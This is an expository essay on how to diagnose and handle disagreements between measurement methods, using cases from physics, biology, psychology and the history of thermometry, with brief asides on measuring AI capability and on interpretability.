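| Expected | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
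| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

In the last row, many laboratories measured the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. This may be partly why that row has the most disagreements. Bailey suggests that in other fields, expectations about the answer discourage researchers from publishing surprising results.

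Judging by these figures, most stated errors are roughly the right size and a few are much too small. If scientists in medicine understated all their errors by the same factor, a factor of about 1.5 would account for the 18 per cent of pairs with z above 2. But it would put only about 0.08 per cent of pairs above 5, and Bailey found 2 per cent. So when a disagreement is very large, multiplying every error by the Birge ratio is usually the wrong correction, because the cause is more likely to be a particular fault in one of the measurements.

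Stated errors can be wrong even when the Birge ratio is low, because chi-squared measures how far the results are from their average, not from the true value. In 1941 Birge averaged eight recent measurements of the speed of light, made by six investigators using four methods, and got 299,776 ± 4 kilometres per second. The eight results agreed well, but the modern value is 299,792, which is higher by four times the stated error. Ernest Lawrence, a colleague at Berkeley, blamed the habit of looking for faults only until the expected number appears. Bailey found signs of this in physics generally, where measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart.

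### Telling the causes apart

A disagreement that remains after these checks usually has one of five causes, and further investigation should turn out differently for each.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Understated noise | Repeat each whole procedure, including setup and calibration | Repeats scatter by more than the stated error, and averaging them closes the gap |
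| A flaw in one method | Change one feature of that method | The gap survives repetition but changes with that feature |
| Two properties under one name | Change something that should affect only one of them | One method's readings move and the other's stay put |
| A law that holds only in part of the range | Plot the gap against the size of the reading | The methods agree in one part of the range and separate in another |
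| A property with no single value | Record the time, place and conditions of every reading | Readings follow the conditions, and the gap closes when both methods work under the same ones |

Repeating a measurement has to include repeating the setup. A thousand readings from a badly installed instrument may still agree closely with each other. Taking the instrument apart and reinstalling it gives a better idea of the noise.

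Flaws in a method can take years to find. Bailey describes several radioactive half-lives measured at the US national standards laboratory that didn't match measurements elsewhere. The staff eventually discovered that a ring holding the samples in position had been slipping slowly for 35 years. In 1996 the German standards laboratory published a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard errors from the accepted one. It took eight years to trace the difference to a plausible but false assumption about one electrical component. The US laboratory once brought in a new team to check every part of an experiment on Planck's constant. The team never found the fault, though later measurements by the same group were normal.

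The largest inconsistency in Bailey's medical data concerns how many children get a fever after two types of whooping cough vaccine. The studies differed in which children they included and how they defined minor reactions. If one study counts any temperature above 38°C and another only those above 39°C, they are measuring different properties, and both can be right. Recounting the cases in both studies with one definition would test whether the definitions explain the difference. If the rates still differed, the next step would be to compare the children, since a vaccine may not cause fever at the same rate in every population.

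A gap between two methods that grows along the scale suggests that some law has stopped holding, as when mercury thermometers made of different glass agree up to 100 degrees and increasingly disagree above it. Comparing averages over the whole range can miss this, because a positive gap at one end may cancel a negative gap at the other. A law can also stop holding abruptly, as when mercury freezes.

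When a property has no single value, the spread in its measurements is easy to mistake for noise. Suppose that thermometers in a room with a stove read anything from 17 to 24 degrees. Someone who ignores their positions will see only scatter, and might report 20.5 ± 2 degrees. Recording the positions would show that the readings rise towards the ceiling and the stove. The room has no single temperature because the air temperature varies from point to point.

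Several causes can operate together. Finding one that accounts for a third of the gap is no reason to stop looking for the rest.

### Changing one feature at a time

The general way to find the cause of a disagreement between two methods is to list every difference between them, change one while keeping the others fixed, and see whether the results then agree. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024), in *Persistent Evidential Discordance*, recommend tracing each result from the raw data to the final claim, because the methods may diverge at any step. They distinguish mistakes, noise and bias, and argue that bias is the most likely cause when a disagreement persists as more data come in.

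Their main example is the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves, faint ripples in space produced by accelerating masses such as colliding stars. Weber hung aluminium bars in a vacuum and looked for vibrations smaller than an atomic nucleus. Heat also makes a bar vibrate, so he counted only spikes that occurred in two bars at the same time. By 1972 other laboratories had begun to report their own attempts, many of which had found nothing. These experiments differed from Weber's in four main ways.

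1. Weber glued crystals to the bar to sense its vibrations, and other laboratories used capacitors.
2. Some of the other bars were pure aluminium or sapphire instead of an aluminium alloy.
3. The electronics that processed the signal were different.
4. Weber's procedure for picking out spikes used only the strength of the signal. Other groups also used its phase, which is the timing of the vibration within each cycle.

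Some of these differences are much easier to test than others. Replacing the bar means building a new experiment, but anyone with a recording can run both spike-finding procedures on it. If the procedures give different results on the same recording, the bars and sensors can't have caused that part of the gap.

One of Weber's mistakes accidentally tested his procedure. He compared his recordings with those from another university and found many spikes that seemed to coincide. But the two laboratories had used different time zones, so the recordings were four hours apart. A gravitational wave could not have caused those coincidences, so Weber's procedure was finding signals where there were none. Shifting one recording on purpose would have been a good check from the start.

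By 1975 many physicists were convinced that Weber had not detected gravitational waves, although nobody had conclusively disproved his results. One argument against his results was that waves as frequent and strong as he reported would have used up the universe's energy implausibly fast. In 2015 a much more sensitive kind of detector, which uses lasers, finally picked up a wave from two merging black holes.

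Changing several features at once makes a result harder to interpret. In 1996 John Bargh and two colleagues reported that people walked more slowly down a corridor after making sentences from words associated with old age, such as "bingo" and "Florida". In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no such effect. They had doubled the number of participants, replaced the stopwatch with infrared sensors, and recruited experimenters who didn't know what the study was about. Any of these changes might have removed the effect. Doyen's group blamed the experimenters' expectations, because the effect appeared only when experimenters knew which participants had seen the words. That comparison is more informative than the failed repetition because it can change what the experimenters know while keeping everything else the same.

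Bargh replied that Doyen's changes had made the effect impossible to observe. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros note that such a reply turns a dispute about a fact into one about relevance, because the second experiment may be correct but test something different. This kind of reply is reasonable if it leads to a new prediction. Bargh could have named the change responsible and predicted that reversing it would restore the effect. Without such a prediction, one could use the same reply to explain away any failed replication.

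When two methods differ in many ways, changing half of the differences at once is quicker than changing them one at a time. If exactly one of sixteen differences causes the gap, four tests are enough to find it, because each test rules out half of those that remain. This approach fails if the gap depends on two features in combination. For example, a glue might disturb the readings only when the sensor is hot. If method A has neither the glue nor the heat and method B has both, adding either one to A changes nothing, which suggests that both are harmless, but removing either one from B closes the gap. Testing changes to each method in turn is therefore worthwhile.

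Closing the gap doesn't prove that the suspected feature caused it. Someone who tries enough adjustments will eventually find one that makes the results agree, and may stop there, as Lawrence described. The best check is to put the suspected feature back and see whether a gap of the same size returns.

Retracing a calculation is sometimes enough to find the assumption behind a disagreement. In 1929 Birge had three values for the speed of light, in kilometres per second. Albert Michelson had obtained 299,796 with a rotating mirror, and Jean Mercier 299,700 with electric waves on a wire. Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey had calculated 299,710 from electrical units, but they had used a standard of electrical resistance, the international ohm, that differed slightly from the one their formula required. When Birge converted the units, their value became 299,790, much closer to Michelson's than to Mercier's,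 so relying on the original majority would have given the wrong answer.

### Bacterial mesosomes

Whether biologists saw mesosomes in bacteria depended mostly on whether they had treated the cells with chemical fixatives. The mesosome was a supposed structure that looked like a pocket of folded membrane under the electron microscope. Biologists usually used fixatives to harden the cells so that they would survive drying and slicing. When they froze the cells very quickly instead, they saw few mesosomes or none.

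Fixing and freezing differ in many ways, so this comparison did not show which difference was the cause. Some biologists therefore froze all their cells but first treated some of them with a fixative. Mesosomes were common in the treated cells and rare in the others, which narrowed the cause to the fixative.

Even this result doesn't show which picture is correct, because the fixative might create mesosomes or might preserve real ones that freezing destroys. Choosing between these explanations requires a case where their predictions differ. For example, if the fixative creates mesosomes, cells left in it longer before freezing should contain more of them. If it only preserves them, they should be present from the start and no more numerous than in the living cell. Biologists came to accept that the fixative creates them, partly because several ways of freezing cells without it gave the same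 result.

Philosophers disagree about what settled whether mesosomes exist. Stegenga's *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009) cites a study by the historian Nicolas Rasmussen as evidence that several methods can agree on something that doesn't exist. Sylvia Culp argued instead that agreement between methods had worked, because the evidence against mesosomes eventually came from a more varied set of techniques than the evidence for them. Hudson thinks that biologists came to trust one way of preparing cells more than the others.

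These accounts are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. Agreement between samples frozen in different ways was the stronger evidence because the samples didn't share a fixative. But biologists could know this only after comparing treated and untreated cells, which is closer to Hudson's kind of reasoning. Without that comparison, counting methods or trusting freezing in general would not have been enough.

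### Questionnaires and laboratory tasks

Psychologists measure people's willingness to take risks mainly with questionnaires or with tasks that put real money at stake, such as choosing between a certain payment and a gamble. In 2017 Renato Frey and colleagues gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults and found only weak correlations between the questionnaires and the tasks. Questionnaires and tasks for self-control also correlate only weakly.

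Weak correlations between two methods could come from noise, as well as from the methods measuring two different properties. In 2018, Craig Hedge and colleagues showed why laboratory tasks are especially prone to noise. Experimental psychologists like tasks that have the same effect on almost everyone, because the average effect is then easy to detect, but these tasks are bad at measuring differences between people.

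In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed. They are slower when the word "red" appears in green, because they have to suppress the habit of reading it. The slowdown is a common measure of self-control. Suppose that it is 70 milliseconds on average, that people's true slowdowns have a standard deviation of 10, and that each person's score has an error of 20. The task's reliability, the share of the variance that comes from real differences between people, is

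10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2

If people's true slowdowns had a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds instead, the reliability would be 0.8, but the error in the average slowdown of fifty people would be about 6 milliseconds instead of 3. The task that is better for showing that the slowdown exists is therefore worse for ranking people by it.

Low reliability makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one, as it did with the tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge. If the true correlation between the task and a questionnaire is 0.5, and the questionnaire's reliability is 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.20, with the first version of the task and 0.40 with the second. Hedge's group gave seven well-known tasks to the same people twice and found reliabilities from 0 to 0.82. Most were low, mainly because people differed little from one another, not because the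 scores were unusually noisy.

Low reliability probably explains part of the gap but not all of it. If the observed correlation were 0.05, correcting for reliability would raise it only to about 0.13. Making the task longer would test this explanation directly. In the example, four times as many trials would halve the error of each person's score and raise the task's reliability from 0.2 to 0.5. If the true correlation is 0.5, the observed correlation should then rise from 0.20 to about 0.32. If it hardly rises, the true correlation is lower, and it becomes more plausible that the methods measure two different properties.

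A questionnaire about risk-taking asks how somebody usually behaves, while a task records a few minutes of behaviour with small stakes. A person could be careful with £5 in a laboratory and still ride a motorcycle without a helmet. Frey's group found that the questionnaires had a common factor, which was stable over six months and related to reports of risky activities such as smoking. This favours the questionnaires if the aim is to predict such activities. But people reported those activities themselves, so some of the relation could be a method effect, caused by how people like to describe themselves. Medical tests for smoking or records of traffic offences would make a better comparison.

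### Whether conflicting evidence can be combined

The Birge ratio applies only to results in the same units, and much conflicting evidence doesn't come in the same units. Stegenga distinguishes *inconsistency*, where one experiment supports a claim and another supports its denial, from *incongruity*, where different kinds of study give results that nobody can compare without further assumptions. A result in mice, a mathematical model and a doctor's experience may all bear on one question, but they can't be averaged because they have no common scale.

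He illustrates this with the spread of influenza. Doctors tended to think the virus travels only by close contact, because outbreaks rarely spread over long distances and hospital staff seldom caught it unless they cared closely for a patient. Some virologists thought it could also travel through the air. They cited mathematical models, mixed results from animal studies, and a case in which one sick passenger infected many others on an aeroplane on the ground. The answer affected which masks hospitals should buy, since surgical masks are cheap, while masks that filter the air are expensive and need individual fitting. In its guidance, the UK Department of Health cited the "balance of evidence" in favour of spread by large droplets and contact, but didn't explain how anyone had weighed the evidence.

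Stegenga concludes that agreement between methods is a useful guide but seldom occurs. When methods conflict, he says, having several of them is "worse than useless", because the variety causes the problem. At worst, nobody can combine different kinds of evidence coherently. Scientists then have to decide which evidence is most relevant, and they have no general rule for that either.

Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, replies that robustness is an aim of research as well as a way to judge finished results. If researchers expect different methods to agree and they don't, the researchers have something specific to explain, and they can look for the explanation in the differences between the methods. Hey's examples come from clinical research, including work on the antibiotic moxifloxacin as a treatment for tuberculosis. In mice, treatments that included the drug greatly shortened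 the time until researchers could no longer grow the bacteria from samples. Trials in patients gave weaker and less consistent results. One analysis of a trial found that samples from African patients took longer to stop growing bacteria than samples from patients elsewhere, which suggests looking at how severe the disease was in each place and how laboratories grew the bacteria.

Stegenga is right that no formula will combine the evidence from mice, models and medical experience, and Hey's reply doesn't provide one. People who must choose masks this winter can't wait until someone finds the cause of the conflict. But calling the conflicting evidence "worse than useless" is too strong. Somebody with only the doctors' observations would have been confident that influenza doesn't travel through the air, and the conflicting evidence showed that this confidence was premature. It also suggested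 asking when the virus spreads through the air, instead of whether it does. The aeroplane case is evidence that it can in some conditions, while the pattern of outbreaks is evidence about how it usually spreads. These findings are compatible, and a hospital may then need filtering masks only for crowded or badly ventilated rooms.

### Averaging, choosing and reporting both

Averaging is right when the results pass the chi-squared test, or when repetition shows that the methods are noisier than their users thought. In the second case the stated errors need enlarging, and the Birge ratio is a reasonable way to do it. When one method is flawed, averaging carries its error into the result. The average of 10.0, 10.1 and 11.0 is about 0.3 too high if the third method is wrong, and about 0.6 too low if only the third method is right.

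Choosing one result requires evidence against the others besides the disagreement itself. Taylor describes how the physicists who revised the physical constants in 1963, 1969 and 1973 discarded some conflicting measurements mainly because they disagreed with the rest. Each time, later experiments indicated that the physicists had probably discarded the wrong ones. As a result, the inverse of the fine-structure constant, a number related to the strength of electromagnetism, changed from 137.0388 to 137.0360 between the first two revisions, by more than four times the combined error. Taylor, who helped make the second and third revisions, adds that keeping the conflicting data would have made matters worse if they had really been unreliable.

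Good reasons to drop a result include a slipped part, a wrong unit, a contaminated sample, or a structure that appears only after a particular chemical treatment. An impossibly small stated error can also be enough. In one comparison of radioactivity in water, a laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true value was about 31. Bailey points out that such a small error on such a large number should have looked suspicious even to someone who didn't know the true value.

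If the cause is still unknown, or the methods measure different properties, it is better to report both results. A psychologist can report a person's questionnaire score and task score separately, and the same applies when an AI model does well on tests and badly in practical use. People can often choose a course of action without settling on a single number. An engineer can build a bridge that is safe whether the load is 10 tonnes or 11. If the bridge is safe only at 10, the engineer should plan for 11 until someone finds out why the methods differ. For the three readings in the example, a useful report would give 10.05 ± 0.14 from the first two methods and 11.0 ± 0.2 from the third, along with every known difference in procedure, so that another laboratory can test those differences.

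## Separating what all methods preserve from what depends on the method

When two methods disagree and nobody can find the cause, their results may still have a lot in common. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer give different numbers for a warm bath, but both give it a higher number than a cold one. Investigators can therefore check which of the statements they want to make about an object stay true when they change the method.

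### Order and steps in the three liquids

A mercury thermometer reads 25, 50 and 75 degrees in three baths. Alcohol and water thermometers give different readings in the same baths, and different steps from one bath to the next.

| Liquid | Readings | Lower step | Upper step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 25, 50, 75 | 25 | 25 |
| Alcohol | 22, 44, 70 | 22 | 26 |
| Water | 5, 26, 57 | 21 | 31 |

All three thermometers put the baths in the same order, but they differ on whether the steps between baths are equal, and the readings don't show which thermometer is right. Similarly, two indices of AI capability may rank models in the same order but give different distances between them.

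The upper step is never smaller than the lower one on the liquid thermometers, but this pattern depends on which thermometers are in the table. A platinum thermometer measures temperature through the electrical resistance of a wire. If its maker marks the resistance at 0 and 100 and divides the range between them evenly, as with the liquids, its lower step is about 25.1 and its upper step about 24.9. Adding platinum to the table doesn't change the order of the baths, but the upper step is now smaller than the lower one on one of the four thermometers.

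Near freezing, a water thermometer doesn't even preserve the order of temperatures, because water contracts as it warms from 0 to about 4 degrees and only then begins to expand. Going by modern figures for water's density, and ignoring the expansion of the glass, the thermometer would read about −0.3 in a bath at 4 degrees, lower than in melting ice, and 0 again in a bath at 8. A table with readings only every 25 degrees doesn't show this.

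Random error also limits what all methods preserve. If each reading can be off by one degree, the readings for two baths half a degree apart may come out in the reverse order on a second thermometer, and that reversal is no evidence about how the liquids expand.

Methods sometimes agree on only part of an order. Suppose that three methods rank objects A, B and C from highest to lowest as ABC, ACB and BAC. All three put A above C, but they don't agree on the order of any other pair. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) warns that it may be possible to order AI models only partially in this way, because one model can be better than another at some tasks and worse at others.

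### Statements that survive a change of scale

In 1932 the British Association appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensations, such as the loudness of a sound. Its 19 members still disagreed when they published their final report in 1940. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that they were really disagreeing about the meaning of "measurement". He proposed classifying scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), his rule was that researchers should use only statistics that don't depend on which of several equally legitimate sets of numbers they choose.

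The *representational theory of measurement* develops this idea. It treats measuring as assigning numbers to objects so that relations between the numbers match relations between the objects, for example by giving the hotter of two bodies the larger number. Usually many assignments preserve these relations, and a *permitted* change replaces one such assignment with another. *Basic Measurement Theory*, which belongs to this tradition, defines a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if no permitted change alters whether it is true. A false statement can therefore be meaningful, such as "ice is hotter than steam", which is false in Celsius, Fahrenheit and every other acceptable scale.

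For each of Stevens's scale types, the table gives a statement that passes this test and one that fails it. The types include *nominal* scales, in which numbers are only labels.

| Scale | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal (football shirts) | Players 4 and 9 are different people | Player 9 has a higher number than player 4 |
| Ordinal (Mohs hardness) | Quartz, at 7, is harder than calcite, at 3 | Two minerals at 6 are harder on average than one at 2 and one at 9 |
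| Interval (Celsius, Fahrenheit) | Tuesday's rise in temperature was 0.95 times Wednesday's | Today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's |
| Ratio (mass) | Two stones together have more mass than a third | The masses of two stones add up to more than the square of a third's |

One counterexample is enough to show that a statement depends on the method. If the team swaps shirts 4 and 9, the player who had the lower number now has the higher one. Squaring every Mohs number keeps the order of the minerals, but it changes the two pairs' averages from 6 and 5.5 to 36 and 42.5, so the other pair now has the higher average. Maxima of 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit have a ratio of 1.10, but in Celsius they are 43.3 and 37.8, with a ratio of 1.15. For stones of 2, 3 and 2 kilograms, 2 + 3 is more than 2 × 2, but in grams, 2,000 + 3,000 is much less than 2,000 × 2,000.

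Whether an arithmetical operation is appropriate for a scale depends on the statement it is used to make. Comparing the average temperatures of January and February requires adding readings, but the same month comes out warmer in Celsius and Fahrenheit. It is not meaningful, however, to say that the maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than the maximum of a third. If the three maxima are 1, 2 and 2 degrees, the statement is true, but on a scale whose zero is one degree higher they become 0, 1 and 1, and it is false.

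Stevens did not want to enforce his rule strictly. He thought most scales in psychology were only ordinal, which made averages and standard deviations improper, but he admitted that psychologists often got useful results by using them anyway. The error in an average depends on how unequal the steps between scores are. A psychologist who doesn't know how unequal they are can stretch the scores in several plausible ways and see whether the conclusion changes.

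### Whether temperature has equal steps

Applying this test requires already knowing which changes are permitted, and that was the point in dispute for temperature. Changing from mercury readings to alcohol readings keeps the order but does not have the form ax + b. If both liquids are legitimate standards, temperature is an ordinal scale, and "the two steps are equal" is true on one thermometer and false on another. If mercury is the only legitimate standard, the scale is an interval scale and the statement is true. Stevens classed Celsius as an interval scale because people mark off equal intervals by equal volumes of expansion, but he did not specify which substance must expand. Narens (1981) points out that anyone who assumes a type of scale implicitly makes empirical assumptions about the variable.

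Historians and philosophers give different dates for when temperature became more than an ordering. Sherry (2011) credits Joseph Black, who studied heat in Scotland around 1760, with making it possible to distinguish thermometers from thermoscopes, which register only order. Skow (2011), in *Does Temperature have a Metric Structure?*, argues that thermodynamics gave only weak reasons to believe in facts about how much hotter one thing is than another, and that the only strong reason comes from statistical mechanics, the later theory that explains heat by the motion of molecules. Both can be right, since scientists may treat a quantity as having equal steps long before they can justify doing so.

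William Thomson's two temperature scales illustrate why thermodynamics might leave the matter open. On the scale he proposed in 1848, a given amount of heat does the same work in an ideal engine for each degree it falls. On the modern scale, which he adopted in 1854, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. Neither scale depends on any liquid, and both put all bodies in the same order. But if both are set to read 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, a bath at 50 on the modern scale is at about 54 on the earlier one.

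### Uses for what changes with the method

The part of a result that changes with the method is also informative, though often about something other than the target property. For example, the difference between two mercury thermometers can be used to measure how differently their glass expands. At 300 degrees on the air thermometer, Regnault's mercury thermometer in crystal read 4.64 degrees higher than the one in ordinary glass. Nearly all of this gap comes from the glass, because mercury's own expansion affects both readings almost equally. Between 0 and 100 degrees, mercury expands by about 1.8 per cent and glass by about 0.25 per cent. The difference of about 1.55 per cent is spread over 100 degrees, so one degree on the scale is about 0.0155 per cent of the mercury's volume. The gap therefore means that the ordinary glass had expanded by about 0.07 per cent more than the crystal, beyond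 any difference that calibration at 0 and 100 had already removed.

An experimenter can work this out without knowing the true temperature of the bath. According to NYU's notes, the other two kinds of glass that Regnault tried gave 251.85 and 251.44 when the air thermometer read 250, both between the readings for crystal and ordinary glass. A glassmaker could have used such readings to compare all four kinds.

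A gap between methods can also provide information about the setting. A balance compares an object with standard masses, while a spring scale measures the pull of gravity on it. If somebody sets both to read 10 kilograms for a stone at the North Pole and takes all three to the equator, the balance will still read 10 kilograms, but the spring scale will read about 50 grams less. Someone who trusts both instruments can use the gap to measure how gravity varies.

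Results may also vary because of a second property that nobody meant to measure. *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* describes a start-up where its author worked, which tested many changes to its sign-up pages. While investigating an unexplained variation in daily sign-ups, he found from the server's log files that far fewer visitors continued whenever the server was slow. Changing the order of two screens had mostly changed how well the site hid the delay, although some of the earlier tests had seemed to show which screens people preferred.

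The same essay retells Richard Feynman's story of an experimenter who wanted rats to enter the third door from wherever he released them. They kept going to the door where the food had been the time before. He repainted the doors, disguised the smell of the food and covered the corridor, but the rats still found that door. Since these changes made no difference, they ruled out paint, smell and the view of the room as the cue. The rats stopped finding the door only when he laid the corridor on sand, which showed that they had been recognizing the sound of the floor.

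The essay advises measuring many things at once, which is sensible but makes a false finding more likely. With twenty extra measurements that are unrelated to the result and to one another, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck. An apparent second property therefore needs checking on new data, as the experimenter did by changing the floor.

Keeping only what stays the same can also remove something real. In his chapter in the volume by Soler and colleagues, Wimsatt retells an example from the psychologist Donald Campbell about satellite pictures of Mars. Engineers combined many images to average out random noise and make the planet's fixed features clearer. The procedure also removed the moon Deimos, because it was never in the same place twice. The scientists knew Deimos was there, so they could adjust the program to find it. If they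 had not known, they might have taken the cleaned picture as evidence that there was no moon.

Wimsatt finds a similar contrast in seventeenth-century philosophy. Galileo, Descartes and Locke held that shape and size belong to objects themselves, while colour, taste and sound depend on the observer. Wimsatt suggests that they drew the line there because people can both see and feel a shape but can only see a colour. This is a good reason to be more confident about shape, but not to ignore colour, since somebody who sees a banana turn from green to yellow learns something about the banana.

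### One cause with many effects

The history of temperature suggests that measurements that agree are trustworthy because their agreement is evidence of a common cause. This is more convincing than the view that fitting together is enough by itself. Fire feels hot, butter melts near it, mercury rises, and the air in a sealed bulb presses harder. Each effect has its own mechanism, but they occur together so regularly that they probably share one cause. Investigators look for a quantity with simple and reliable links to as many of the effects as possible, and when they find one they call it temperature. They don't have to define temperature first.

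The requirement of simple links matters because many different scales can agree about order. Let T be temperature measured from absolute zero. Its square, S, puts all bodies in the same order. The pressure of a thin gas at constant volume is proportional to T, but to the square root of S. Someone could also invent a quantity that equals T up to 68 degrees and T + 38 above that, but every law about it would need an exception at the jump. Simplicity therefore provides a reason to prefer some steps to others, which comparing the three liquids did not. This reason isn't always decisive, because Thomson's 1848 scale also had a simple link, to the work an engine can do.

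A cause with many effects is also easier to come across than a cause with few. If one property has 50 observable effects and 100 other properties have one each, an effect chosen at random has a one in three chance of coming from the first property. If 1,000 other properties have one each, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. An investigator's expectation of finding an important cause behind an effect should therefore depend on how common such causes are, which is hard to know in advance.

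A more serious difficulty is that two different properties may vary together in every object anyone has examined. People who own only iron objects might measure each one on a balance and by how much water it displaces. The two methods would always agree, even about ratios, because an iron object with twice the mass displaces twice the water. Since the methods work in completely different ways, these people might reasonably conclude that both measure one property, the "amount" of an object. But the methods would disagree once somebody brought in a piece of pine, because a kilogram of pine, held under water, displaces about 2,000 cubic centimetres, and a kilogram of iron displaces about 127.

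The conclusion was partly right for iron, since the amount of iron determines both the mass and the volume. The mistake was to expect the same of other materials. A third method of measuring mass or volume would not have revealed this mistake, however different its mechanism. To find out whether methods respond to a single property, investigators therefore need to vary the objects as well as the methods.

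### Human reports as instruments

People's reports of hot and cold mostly agree with thermometers, but they also depend on other things, such as how fast an object draws heat from the skin. This is why a steel spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer. A neural network trained to reproduce thousands of such reports might match people's judgements almost perfectly, but it would also rate the steel spoon as colder. Its agreement with people would be no evidence about temperature, because it learned from their reports.

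This comparison is relevant to a proposal for automating *interpretability*, the study of what the parts of a neural network do. People would examine parts of a network and write explanations of them, and another network would learn to write similar explanations. The objection is that a thermometer not only saves people the trouble of touching things but also gives a single number that anyone can compare with other numbers to predict what will happen. When two bodies touch, the one with the higher reading will cool and the other will warm up. Somebody had to discover this pattern to make a useful thermometer, but training a network to imitate explanations doesn't require anyone to discover anything.

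Reports may still be useful as measurements, although the objection is right about imitation. Someone could leave the same small wooden block against each object until the block stopped warming or cooling, and then touch the block. The two spoons would now seem equally warm, because the skin touches wood both times. This is still a human report, but most of the effect of the object's material is gone. Comparing how warm the object and the block feel would also give a rough idea of how fast the object conducts heat. When the property being measured is itself a feeling, such as pain, no other measurement may be closer to it than a report.

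### Deciding which methods to admit

Which results all methods preserve depends on which methods are compared. If the set contains only one thermometer, all its results are preserved, because there are no other readings to compare them with. If the set includes a broken thermometer that always reads 20, not even the order of the baths is preserved. Including a poor method can therefore hide a real regularity, and using too narrow a set can make an accident look like a regularity, as happened with the upper and lower steps of the three liquids.

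Investigators need a reason to exclude a method other than its disagreement with the rest. Regnault's comparability test can provide one, but a water thermometer could pass it near freezing, because two water thermometers would give the same below-zero reading in a bath at 4 degrees. A better test uses only the water thermometer and two equal quantities of water, one at 0 degrees and the other at 8. The thermometer reads 0 in both. If they were at the same temperature, mixing them should change nothing, but the mixture settles at about 4 degrees and the reading falls to −0.3. The water thermometer therefore fails on its own readings, regardless of what a mercury or alcohol thermometer would show. This is a reason to exclude it near freezing, but not at 50 degrees.

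If an investigator drops every method that breaks an ordering, the remaining methods will always preserve it. It is better to write down the rules for including methods before comparing results, apply them to every method, and then report which methods and what range the agreement covers. The biologist Richard Levins, from whom Wimsatt took the term "robust", thought of a set of models as a sample from all possible models, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Wimsatt adds that nobody can be sure the sample is representative, so the procedure is fallible. Most investigators also choose from the methods they know how to use, which are not a random sample.

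A theory can add to the list of permitted changes. *Basic Measurement Theory* acknowledges that its condition may be necessary for meaningfulness but not sufficient. In classical mechanics, one might also require a statement to stay true for an observer moving at a constant speed, a requirement that nobody could have learned from the units alone. Suppose a train travels at 100 kilometres an hour and a car beside it at 50. The statement that the train is twice as fast is true in miles as well as in kilometres, so it passes the test for a ratio scale. But relative to a cyclist moving the same way at 20, the train travels at 80 and the car at 30, so the ratio is no longer two.

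## Extending a measure to new ranges and correcting its starting point

Two methods can agree closely in one range and give very different results outside it. Suppose a new pressure gauge has an error that grows with the cube of the pressure, from 0.1 units at a pressure of 100 to 100 units at a pressure of 1,000. A trusted older gauge works only up to 100, and its readings scatter by about half a unit. Someone who compares the two gauges will find no disagreement and have no warning that the new one is off by 10 per cent at 1,000.

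Some real gauges behave like this. Many measure pressure by how far it bends a piece of metal, and they show *hysteresis*, meaning that the reading depends on whether the pressure rose or fell to its present value. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, quotes Bridgman's observation that this effect may be too small to notice at low pressures and become important at high ones. An experimenter can detect hysteresis with a single gauge by adding weights to a piston and then removing them, but this check would miss an error that is the same in both directions.

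Chang sets two requirements for extending a measure. *Conformity* means the new readings fit whatever people already have reason to believe about the new range. *Overlap* means the old and new methods give consistent results wherever both work. The imaginary gauge meets the overlap requirement, and it could fail conformity only if somebody already knew roughly what to expect at 1,000.

### Frozen mercury

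Johann Gmelin, who travelled in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, recorded a temperature of −120°F with a mercury thermometer. NYU's notes quote his description of the cold: smoke would not rise from the chimneys, and birds fell out of the air as if dead. These signs were consistent with −120°F, but they would also have been consistent with −50°F. The reading was too low because the mercury had frozen, and mercury shrinks a great deal as it freezes.

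In December 1759 Joseph Adam Braun, a professor in St Petersburg, put a mercury thermometer into a mixture of nitric acid and snow. According to Blagden's *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver* (1783), the reading fell to −100, then −244 and −352 in successive trials, and Braun found that the mercury had solidified. He later broke a thermometer and flattened the metal with a pestle. Yet he still treated the whole drop in the reading as a drop in temperature, and people at first put mercury's freezing point five or six hundred degrees below zero.

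Blagden thought the discovery owed something to luck. An alcohol thermometer would have sunk only a few degrees in the same mixture, and Braun, who was trying to produce extreme cold, might have given up. Using both instruments would have been better than using either alone, because a gap of some 300 degrees between their readings would have been hard to ignore.

Thomas Hutchins, the governor of a trading post on Hudson Bay, found the true freezing point of mercury in the winter of 1781–82, using apparatus that Henry Cavendish had designed. He placed a small mercury thermometer inside a glass cylinder of mercury and stood the cylinder in a freezing mixture. While the mercury in the cylinder is partly solid and partly liquid, it stays at its freezing point, just as a glass of water stays at 0°C until it has all turned to ice. The thermometer inside therefore settles at that temperature without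 freezing.

Cavendish's *Observations on Mr. Hutchins's Experiments for Determining the Degree of Cold* (1783) reports that a thermometer surrounded by mercury in a freezing mixture stayed at −40°F for about half an hour, while another, directly in the mixture, kept sinking. In one experiment a thermometer in the mixture sank to −450, although the mixture was never colder than −46. The other 404 degrees came from the mercury in the thermometer shrinking as it froze. In another experiment, the thermometer surrounded by mercury fell to −43, rose to −40 within half a minute and stayed there for 17 minutes. The surrounding mercury had cooled below its freezing point before it began to freeze, so the steady reading was the one to use as the freezing point.

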